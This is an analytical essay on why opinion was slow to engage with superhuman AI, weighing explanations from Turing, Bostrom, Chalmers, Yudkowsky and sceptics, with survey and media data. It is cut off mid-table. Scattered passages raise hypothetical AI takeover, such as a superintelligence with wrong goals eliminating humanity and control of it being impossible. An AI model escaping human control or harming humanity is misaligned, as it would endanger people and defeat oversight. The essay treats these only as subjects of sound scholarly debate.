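# Why public and expert opinion has been slow to engage with superhuman artificial intelligence

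## What counts as a slow response, and how an explanation can be tested

Superhuman artificial intelligence, or superintelligence, is a hypothetical system that would be much better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Scientists and philosophers have discussed the possibility since about 1950, and some of them expected it to matter more than any earlier invention. For most of that time, the public, universities and governments paid it little attention. Writers have offered several explanations, but they disagree about whether this inattention is odd. On one view, there was too little evidence for the prospect to deserve more notice.

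The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), which describes an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every field. Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A chess program doesn't qualify because it does only one thing. Bostrom argues that companies and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they are not intellects and a single brain outperforms them at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

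Bostrom left open whether such an intellect would be conscious. Someone can believe that no machine will ever feel anything and still expect machines to out-think people in every field, so doubting machine consciousness is not the same as doubting superhuman AI. The philosopher David Chalmers also separated intelligence from consciousness. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) proposed to measure intelligence by behaviour alone, and added that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

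Superhuman AI is also a much narrower subject than AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of US adults have heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26% in 2022, but many of them may be thinking of a chatbot that drafts their emails.

### Four things that can be slow

Suppose a nurse hears a long radio interview about superhuman AI and comes away thinking it could well arrive while her children are in their twenties. A month later, when a pollster asks what she wants from the government, she names rent, hospital staffing and the price of petrol. She has never written to a politician about AI, given money to a group working on it or changed her vote over it.

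The nurse has heard of superhuman AI and believes it plausible, but she doesn't rank it as important and hasn't acted on it. Whether she has engaged with the prospect depends on whether we measure awareness, belief, priority or action, and a population can be quick with one and slow with another. Priority is easy to confuse with worry. The nurse might well say "very worried" if the pollster asked her about AI directly, but salience, which is how high people rank an issue among all their concerns, can only be measured when other issues are on the list.

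Even then, the question's format matters. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that, before the US midterm elections of November 2026, about four in ten registered voters wanted Congress to give high priority to new laws on AI, compared with about eight in ten for the cost of living. Respondents to a question like that can call several things a high priority, so it is a weaker measure of salience than a question that forces them to choose.

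Some measures mix the four. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts respondents as aware if they list AI, robots or computers, but treats "technology" as too vague. The question has the advantage of not suggesting AI to respondents. But people who have read about the danger and dismiss it will leave AI off the list, and the group will record them as unaware. The measure therefore counts people who have heard of the danger, find it plausible and rank it near the top of the possible causes of extinction.

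A poll can distinguish these things by asking about each one. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults separate questions about the likelihood of greater-than-human machine intelligence, their worry about AI's effects, the chance of extinction and the most likely threats to humanity's existence.

### From 1950 to the 2026 midterms

Alan Turing (1950), a British mathematician who helped to found computer science, expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that a machine better than humans at every intellectual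 activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Academics largely ignored the article. More than thirty years later, Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, still described the philosophy of superintelligence as a discipline nobody had founded. Chalmers complained in 2010 that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had taken little interest in the idea, and that the discussion had gone on mostly in internet forums, popular books and the workshops of one independent institute. He did list exceptions, including symposia at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

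Wider notice came in 2014 with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking applauded, according to *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). Mass awareness of AI dates from late November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. By autumn 2026 AI had become a prominent issue in American politics. NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy* listed it among five big issues of the midterm campaign, and *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on which party voters trusted more to handle it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superhuman AI. The issues that mattered most to voters were still the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad,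 2026).

Whether the response was slow depends on the standard used. Superhuman AI hasn't arrived, so its arrival can't be the standard. Nearly everyone was slow for half a century or more if we count from the date the argument appeared in print, but the verdict is much less clear if we judge by the evidence available at the time. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and readers who dismissed that date were right to do so. It is safest to use "slow" to mean only that the response came long after publication, and to leave open whether people were wrong to respond late.

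### The candidate explanations

Three explanations dominate the literature. The first is that people judge what machines can do, and how fast the world can change, from what they have seen in their own lifetimes. The second is that people outside the technical field don't know how AI systems work or how quickly they improve. The third is that people resist a mechanistic view of the mind, which holds that thinking is wholly produced by physical processes that a machine could in principle reproduce. Dualists, who believe the mind is something more than the physical brain, have an obvious reason to doubt that engineers could build a mind.

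Rival explanations are less flattering to the people who raised the alarm, or at least depend less on the psychology of those who ignored it. Researchers and companies may have had professional and financial incentives to avoid a speculative and unwelcome subject. People may have waited for others to react, and taken each other's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where many members of a group privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others reject it. People may also have had more pressing worries. Or the evidence for the prospect of superhuman AI may have been weak, in which case inattention was sensible.

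Several of these explanations could be true together, because they concern different kinds of engagement. Pressing worries could explain why the nurse ranks AI low, and dualism could explain why someone else thinks superhuman AI is impossible, but neither explains both.

The weak-evidence account also differs from most of the others, which are debunking explanations. They attribute a belief to causes unrelated to whether it is true, such as career incentives or a wish for human superiority. Every side can use such explanations. Wilks, a computer scientist, attributed the revival of alarm about superintelligence partly to science fiction. Even a correct debunking explanation does not settle whether the belief is true. If every sceptic in 1970 had been a dualist protecting his self-esteem, it would not follow that superhuman AI was coming.

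### What a good explanation has to predict

Almost any of these explanations sounds plausible after the fact. A useful one must also predict who will be slow to respond, when they will stop being slow and what will prompt them to change. The explanations differ a good deal in what they predict.

| Explanation | Who should be slow | When it should end | What should move people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short historical perspective | People who know little of how technology has changed over centuries | When a machine breaks the pattern of their own lifetime | Evidence about long-run change |
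| Unfamiliarity with the field | Outsiders, far more than AI researchers | As knowledge of the systems spreads | Teaching and demonstrations |
| Resistance to mechanistic views | Dualists, compared with equally informed people who aren't | Late, since views of the mind change slowly | Arguments about minds, much more than news of progress |
| Professional and financial incentives | People whose income or standing the subject threatens | When the subject gains funding and prestige | A change of job, or retirement |
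| Waiting for others | People who think their peers are calm | Suddenly, once a few respected people speak | Learning what peers really think |
| More pressing worries | People under strain, in priority and action but not in belief | When other troubles recede or AI reaches wages and bills | Links to daily life |
| Weak evidence | Everyone, experts included | In step with technical results | Results, and little else |

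Nearly every explanation fits the surge of attention after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People who judged AI by the machines they had known all their lives had now met one that broke the pattern. People who knew nothing about the field could try its product for themselves, those waiting for others to speak up heard many people talking at once, and those who wanted evidence got some. Timing on that scale can't distinguish between the explanations, so testing them depends mostly on the other two predictions.

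Comparing insiders with outsiders is a sharper test. If ignorance of the technology kept people calm, AI researchers should have engaged long before anyone else. Chalmers counted AI researchers among the uninterested, which is evidence against this explanation, though it is one philosopher's impression of a large profession. The explanation could still hold if the ignorance that mattered was of the arguments about AI risk, since a researcher in 2010 could easily have had technical familiarity (knowing how AI systems work and how fast they improve) without knowing those arguments. Wilks advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author knows anything about the technology, so he would expect people who know the technology to be calmer and outsiders to worry sooner.

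Explanations that otherwise make the same predictions can differ on what would move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that everyday harms mobilise the public better than talk of catastrophe does. Such a result would favour the explanation that people have more pressing worries over the explanation that they are dualists, because a story about lost jobs gives a dualist no new reason to think that a machine could have a mind.

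### What each kind of evidence can establish

Texts can show when an idea was stated, but they are much worse at showing how common it was. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces the expectation that machines would take control to Turing in 1951 and the intelligence explosion to Good in 1959, so the neglect of the 1970s can't be explained by nobody having thought of the argument. Good wrote in 1962 that a majority of scientists had at first denied that intelligent machinery was feasible, but he gave no count. The texts are also a biased sample, because people who found the subject absurd sometimes wrote to say so, while people who never thought about it left nothing to read.

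Surveys can measure how many people are indifferent, but their results have sampling error. For a share $p$ in a random sample of $n$ people, the margin of error at the 95% level is roughly $\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* used samples of 300, so the figure in its title could be off by about five percentage points even if the respondents had been drawn at random from the public. They were instead users of Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Changes in wording also make results harder to compare. Pew dropped a short preamble from its question about awareness of AI in 2026, so the rise from 47% in 2025 to 48% in 2026 is very weak evidence that awareness grew.

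The larger difficulty is that a single survey shows correlation, while every explanation in the table is a claim about cause. Two things are correlated if they tend to go together, across people or across years, but one causes the other only if changing the first would change the second. Suppose a poll finds that people who can explain how a language model works are also more worried about superhuman AI. The knowledge may have produced the worry, worried people may have read up on the subject, or a job in software may give people both. The poll results would be the same in all three cases, but teaching the public how language models work would make it more worried only in the first.

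Experiments can tell these cases apart. A researcher randomly assigns people to read either an explanation of how AI systems improve or something irrelevant. The groups then differ, on average, only in what they read, so if one ends up more concerned by a margin too large to be chance, the reading caused the difference. But an experiment shows only what can change people's minds this year, over perhaps half an hour. If a lesson changes minds in 2026, that doesn't prove that the lack of such lessons held people back in 1970.

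The best evidence about what did happen often comes from comparing attention before and after an event. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) analysed more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. The share that discussed AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Two possible causes came shortly before the rise. One was a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most present AI, and the other was a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Fast and Horvitz called the cause unclear, which seems right, since the timing doesn't favour the technical progress over the publicity.

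When attention jumps suddenly at a known date, fewer rival explanations are plausible. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the outlets in its sample went from an average of 132 articles on AI a month before ChatGPT's release to 842 a month after it. Anything else that happened in late November 2022 is unlikely to have caused that increase. But the articles were about AI in general, and they record what editors chose to print, not what readers came to believe about superhuman machines. The jump also doesn't show which feature of the release mattered, because the release gave people evidence of what the technology could do, first-hand experience of it and a topic that everybody else was discussing, all in the same week.

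## The explanations that writers have given since Turing

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) already contains most of the explanations that later writers gave. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He then answered nine objections, explaining why some are wrong and, for others, only why people find them attractive.

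Turing named one objection to the idea of thinking machines "heads in the sand". Its holders feel that such machines would be too dreadful, so they hope and believe that there can't be any. Turing thought that few people put it so openly but that it affects most of those who consider the subject. He expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection, and suggested that its holders needed consolation more than argument.

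According to the theological objection, thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this restricts an omnipotent God, who could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit. He added that engineers who built the machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. He wasn't much impressed by such arguments, and recalled that people had once quoted scripture against Copernicus.

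The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised the objection from consciousness in 1949, when he said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks, though in practice we politely assume that other people do. He expected that if a machine could discuss its own sonnet under close questioning, most of Jefferson's supporters would give up the objection rather than accept that they might be the only thinker in the world. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but didn't believe that we must solve the mystery before we can say how well a machine would do in his test.

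In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that her evidence came from a machine that didn't learn, and that engineers might build one that learns as a child does. He added that machines often surprised him, and that people who think machines can't surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

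Turing thought that people who insisted a machine would never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream were generalising from experience. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and fit for one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing wrote that, a few years earlier, people who had heard little about digital computers found it hard to believe what the computers could do if someone described it without explaining how they were built.

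Short historical perspective, unfamiliarity with the field and resistance to mechanistic views of the mind all appear in some form in Turing's paper. Turing never listed them, though, and he was explaining why people doubted that machines could think, not why they ignored superhuman ones. None of the later writers discussed below offers all three explanations together either.

In his 1951 BBC talk, Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which nobody worries about because we have lived beside them for so long without their getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, but said only that it would come within the next thousand years, if at all. A listener who remained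 more worried about immediate problems such as rationing was not obviously making a mistake.

### Bostrom on a subject without a discipline

Bostrom used Turing's image again in 1997, when he urged philosophers to study what was coming and "not to stick our heads in the sand". He attributed the neglect mainly to how universities divide up their work, and less to fear. He argued that problems spanning several sciences are too hard for any one specialist, so scientists ignore them or leave them to politicians and the popular press. Superhuman AI is a clear case because a serious forecast needs some neuroscience, computer engineering and philosophy. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have had a motive for avoiding the subject, since no field was responsible for studying it.

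Bostrom also complained that nearly all political thinking treats the human condition as fixed, assuming that wealth can grow and cultures can change but human nature will stay the same. He called this a mental block. His explanation is similar to the one that blames a short historical perspective, except that he thought the assumption had probably never been true, because speech, writing and medicine had already changed people.

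Bostrom expected readers to object that all this was pure speculation and belonged in science fiction. He replied that "we can know nothing about such matters" is itself a philosophical claim that needs an argument. That is a fair answer to a critic who says that knowledge here is impossible, but a weak one to a critic who says only that nobody's guesses have been any good so far. In 1997 Bostrom himself guessed that there was a better than even chance of superintelligence within 40 years. In a 2008 postscript to his other paper of that period, he put the chance by 2033 at less than half. The figures don't contradict each other, because the deadlines are a few years apart, but it is hard to say what evidence a reader in 1998 could have used to choose between them.

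His answer to critics who pointed at AI's record is stronger. Progress had nearly stopped in the 1970s and 1980s, and many people took this as a sign that the whole project was hopeless. Bostrom's reply starts from an estimate of how much computing a brain does. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, each with about $5 \times 10^3$ connections that carry some 100 signals a second, and he allowed 5 bits for each signal:

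$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^3) \times 10^2 \times 5 \approx 10^{17} \text{ operations per second.}$$

The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure, $10^{14}$ operations per second, by estimating the computation needed to imitate the retina and scaling up to the whole brain. AI researchers' computers in those decades managed about $10^6$, roughly the level of an insect. Computing kept getting cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast. Researchers went from machines costing ten million dollars in the mid-1960s to workstations costing ten thousand in the late 1980s, and so gained almost no computing power.

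If inadequate hardware held the field back, the failures were bound to happen whether or not human-level AI was possible, so they are no evidence that it is impossible. The weak point is the assumption about hardware. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines of that power, so this didn't refute him, but it made the hardware explanation less convincing. The failures were still good evidence of how far to trust AI researchers who promised quick results.

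### Speculation and respectability

Chalmers suggested in one sentence that academics had resisted the idea of an intelligence explosion perhaps because of its "highly speculative flavor." He put more work into making the idea less speculative, by stating it as premises and a conclusion so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He argued, for example, that the human brain is a machine, and that within centuries we will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. Such an emulation would be human-level AI, so he concluded that there will be human-level AI unless something like a war or a ban intervenes.

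Laying the argument out this way shows how much of the resistance came from non-mechanistic views of the mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose both argued that no computer program could do what the brain does. But both allowed that the brain may be some other kind of mechanical system, and Chalmers points out that engineers could then build a machine of that kind. The objection Chalmers took most seriously is that the brain isn't a mechanical system at all, which fits best with dualism. So if academics neglected the subject because they resisted mechanism, they held a stronger view than some of the best-known critics of AI defended in print. Whether ordinary people hold that stronger view is a question for the psychological studies.

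In his reply to the 26 commentaries a journal printed on the paper, Chalmers counted about four that endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely and another eleven or so that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. He counted three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. He judged that four of those seven had expressed their scepticism without really engaging his arguments. This suggests reflexive dismissal, though Chalmers was judging his own critics. The sample also probably underrepresents people who think the subject is beneath discussion, since they don't usually write commentaries on it.

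The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, culture adds to what people can do, and Hanson expected such trends to produce vastly greater intelligence anyway. If he is right, academics who ignored the intelligence explosion missed very little. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the timing. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise 90 points in three centuries, which would make people much cleverer than anyone now alive but would not open a gap like the one between a human and a mouse. Cultural growth might do more, but Chalmers found no argument that it would open such a gap within centuries. Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument, although it depends on his premise that machines will improve faster than the trends Hanson relied on.

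Conitzer, an AI researcher then at Duke University, watched Bostrom speak at the field's 2016 conference in Phoenix and described his colleagues' reactions in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Some complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. Others called for open minds without endorsing him. Conitzer assumed that most shrugged and went back to work, and he asked why they did.

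His answer starts with the field's history. Early researchers promised too much, their methods worked on toy problems but failed on real ones, and AI lost its reputation and funding more than once. Researchers learned to be careful, and many who worked on machine learning stopped calling their subject AI. By 2016 the community had fought hard for its standing as a science, and it avoided anything that looked like hype. When Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the conference that Bostrom's talk was "blissfully devoid of any data", the audience laughed in support, though Etzioni admitted that the lack of data was inherent to the problem.

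Besides this concern for respectability, which researchers might have whatever the truth about superintelligence, Conitzer lists reasons that do bear on the truth. Researchers believed that several necessary components were still missing. They had repeatedly seen a special-purpose method pass a supposed test of intelligence, such as chess, and then prove little use for anything else, so they had learned to conclude that the hard problems lay elsewhere. They also distrusted long forecasts. In 2016, the end of the century was further away than Turing's 1936 paper, which founded the theory of computing. Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main professional association, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea.

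If Conitzer is right, researchers were calm partly because they knew the technology, the opposite of what the unfamiliarity explanation predicts. But he doesn't treat their calm as reliable, because most researchers had also dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the method behind the field's recent successes, until a stubborn few made it succeed. His evidence is what he saw at one conference, and he had a stake in the subject because he held a grant from a programme that Elon Musk had funded to keep AI beneficial. Later interviews and records provide more evidence about careers and reputations than one witness can.

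### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about superhuman AI since the 1990s and later became known for warning of its dangers. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on people's pride or metaphysical beliefs. It concerns AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and he expected superhuman AI to come after that.

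1. A fire alarm does more than tell people that there may be a fire. It lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so that nobody looks foolish for leaving the building. Without it, people will often sit in a room that is filling with smoke because the others are sitting too, as a well-known experiment on bystanders found.
2. An event could do the same for AI only if people agreed on its meaning and felt free to react to it in public.
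3. Even the people who build a new technology often can't tell that it is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction very unlikely three years before he oversaw the first one.
4. Experts judge how far off a result is by how hard it looks with the tools they have now, and it can go on looking hard until shortly before somebody does it.
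5. People who say they will worry once they see some particular sign have seldom committed themselves to it in advance. When the sign comes, they can explain how the machine did it and stop being impressed.

Yudkowsky concluded that no event before superhuman AI arrives will make it respectable to be alarmed, so people who wait for one will wait too long.

Conitzer's account of chess supports the last of these premises. Researchers had a rueful saying about it, that "once we solve something, it's not considered AI anymore". The historical cases are much weaker support. Wright's and Fermi's predictions are famous because they were wrong, but experts have also called many inventions distant that did turn out to be distant. To know how reliable such predictions are, we would need to count both kinds.

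Yudkowsky's conclusion also looks too strong as it stands. ChatGPT's release made it much easier to talk about AI in public, even though it fell far short of the event he had in mind. He could answer that an alarm is meant to produce agreement on what to do, and that the release only started a conversation. On that reading, his argument explains slow action better than slow awareness or belief.

### The case that the neglect was reasonable

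Other writers think the slow engagement needs little explanation. Two surveys, both unsympathetic, collect their objections to concerns about AI risk. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) suggests asking doubters to prove that superintelligence could never arise, but hardly any doubters claim that. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), most people in the camp that calls superintelligence impossible give it a very small chance, usually above zero.

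The earlier catalogue also argues that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against the sceptics. But $p \times \infty = \infty$ for any probability $p$ above zero, so the calculation gives the same answer for a one in ten chance as for one in a trillion. It would equally oblige us to put any other far-fetched threat to the universe ahead of everything else. A sceptic who cares about how likely things are can reasonably ignore this argument.

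The most technical case is David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad, a philosopher, attacks the idea that machines which improve themselves would keep accelerating. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a process that speeds up in one place soon has to wait for something slower elsewhere. A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let $I$ be the intelligence of the best system and suppose that it improves at the rate

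$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k I^{\beta},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. The exponent $\beta$ combines two effects, since cleverer systems do better research but the remaining problems are harder. If $\beta$ is above 1, growth runs away within a finite time. If it equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the percentage gain shrinks every year. Good's argument of 1965 gives a reason to think that $\beta$ is positive, but it needs $\beta$ to be at least 1 or so.

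The computer scientist Drew McDermott had made a similar objection to Chalmers's argument. If each step up in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before, the total approaches a limit, just as 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for every step, but conceded that one can then question whether such steps will keep coming. Definitions can't settle that question, which is the main point in dispute. The best reply to Thorstad is that superhuman AI doesn't require an explosion, since steady progress would also get there, only later. His argument is a good reason to have doubted that a self-improving machine would suddenly take over, but a much weaker reason to have ignored superhuman AI altogether.

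Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and that human minds aren't general-purpose. He also argued that thinking alone can't solve problems, because experiments take time. The last point is a serious one about speed. The first is weaker than it seems, because one can define superhuman AI field by field, without a single scale. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be centred on humans, Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something we care about.

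In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe, but he counted this among the unsolved problems that we can rationally expect to solve. He thought a small remaining danger shouldn't delay the benefits of AI. But people solve problems by working on them, so expecting success can't justify everybody's inattention. That expectation is also less secure if a first failure might leave no chance to try again, since most engineering proceeds by trial and error.

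In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport asked how the subject had become so prominent. He thought that people who had spent years working out what a superintelligence would do had come to assume that one would arrive, which was the claim that needed an argument. This is a good warning about a small community that talks mostly to itself, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Chalmers and Bostrom did argue that superintelligence would arrive, whether or not their arguments were good.

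*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of the sceptical view. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect the large effects to take decades even if the methods improve fast, because people and institutions change slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that power matters more than intelligence, and that people can limit the power they give to a machine without first working out how to give it good values.

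If that is right, the public will have time to react to effects as they appear, and slow engagement has done little harm. The strongest reply is that the argument depends on people continuing to decide how fast to adopt AI and how much power to give it. Competition between companies or countries might push people to give it more power than they would like, and AI systems that did much of the research themselves would remove some of the human delay. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to make society more resilient, which is a form of engagement with AI, though not with superhuman AI in particular.

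Other writers have defended the neglect as a matter of priorities. McDermott thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved the attention instead, and Dennett said the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

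That reply seems right, and it leaves the sceptics with a strong case for neglect by the general public but a weak one for neglect by universities, which exist partly to examine unlikely ideas. Before about 2010, the evidence was so thin that almost anyone could be excused for disbelief. Even Chalmers thought then that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years. Most people also had good reason to give other things priority. It is much harder to defend the fact that almost no academics studied the question, because a hundred researchers would have cost so little.

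### Debunking on both sides

Many of these writers answer their opponents' beliefs and also explain why they hold them. Turing said that intellectuals were protecting their sense of superiority. Kelly compared the expectation of superhuman AI to a religious belief. The catalogues include similar remarks from both camps. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes a complaint that "a kind of denialism is emerging" among AI researchers, and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* quotes a sceptic who calls belief in superintelligence "blind faith unsupported by facts".

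*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) makes fun of the habit of dismissing a belief by explaining its psychological origin. The parody pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human being, although cranes and cargo ships already are. One section claims that people evolved a fear of big things because large rivals could hurt our ancestors or steal their mates. It concludes that, since evolution is the true source of the belief in supersized machines, we can safely assume that the belief is false.

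The joke is that the section treats a debunking explanation as a refutation. Such an explanation can still do something useful, and Bayes' rule shows what. Let $T$ be the claim that superhuman AI is coming and $B$ the fact that a certain person believes it. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid B)}{P(\text{not } T \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}.$$

If science fiction, loneliness or a salary would have led the person to believe the claim just as readily whether or not it was true, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and learning what he believes should not change our odds. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives no information about the temperature, so its reading isn't evidence that the room is not at 20 degrees. Debunking can therefore cancel testimony, but it can't turn it into evidence for the other side. If both camps succeed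 in debunking each other, we are left with the arguments about AI itself.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, said about the risks and effects of AI. It covers nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model compared the two versions and settled the final one. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, and the models classed 106 of these as pessimistic, 87 as optimistic and 16 as neutral.

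In the catalogue of arguments, speakers on both sides explained away their opponents' views. Six pessimists argued that complacency and denial delay work on safety, because people have never seen an AI catastrophe, don't feel the danger, or avoid a subject that unsettles them. Among the optimists, two said a century of robot fiction had taught people to be afraid, one blamed the fear on the status anxiety of clever men, and one called talk of doom a new religion. But these were minor themes. Twelve speakers described a superintelligence with the wrong goals eliminating humanity, and ten said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

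Koçak and colleagues then used the models to compare optimists' chains of reasoning with pessimists', one pair at a time. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk (82%) as reaching conclusions that one person couldn't hold together. They then searched each of these pairs for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. On average, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about value judgements. Present facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%.

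Those percentages need some caution, partly because the models supplied at least one unstated premise for 76% of conclusions in the whole collection, assuming that the speaker was being coherent. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation and found nothing invented, which is reassuring about the extraction. One host chose the guests, many of whom are prominent in technology, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The study also examines the reasons that people gave for their views, which may not be their actual reasons for holding them.

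Explaining why people hold their views on AI risk does little to settle who is right, as the disagreement between two researchers shows. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, told Fridman that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development will keep them manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do at present. According to the analysis, they disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether humanity's past success in finding countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second attempt. Even if LeCun's profession explains his calm and Yampolskiy's temperament explains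 his alarm, those explanations don't answer any of these questions.

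## The record of past predictions about technology

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about whether history is a guide to superhuman AI. People who take superhuman AI seriously often claim more broadly that others dismiss it because they judge by a single lifetime. If that is right, people who know more about long-run history should find superhuman AI easier to believe in, and past dismissals of new technology should have often proved wrong.

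### The case from long-run growth

Economic growth is the best case for this claim. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky charts the size of the world economy twice from the same data. The first chart starts in about 1950 and shows a nearly straight line, because the economy has grown by a few percent in most years that anyone alive remembers. Readers naturally expect the line to continue. The second starts in 5000 BC and shows an economy that hardly grows for thousands of years and then shoots up almost vertically. Karnofsky thinks nearly all news and analysis assumes the pattern in the first chart.

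He also argues that the growth we are used to can't last. At 2% a year the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}.$$

If the world economy kept growing at about 2% a year for another 8,200 years, each atom in our galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's, since the galaxy probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms. People have been farming for longer than 8,200 years, so that date is not absurdly distant by historical standards. Karnofsky concludes that steady growth will give way to stagnation, explosion or collapse.

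Technological change has also sped up. According to Max Roser's *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023), our ancestors made stone tools 3.4 million years ago and took another 2.4 million years to control fire. For most of history, people in old age still relied on the tools they had known as children. But the Moon landing came only 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903.

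Hanson, the economist who argued with Chalmers about intelligence explosions, looked for a pattern in these accelerations. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) models two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
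| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

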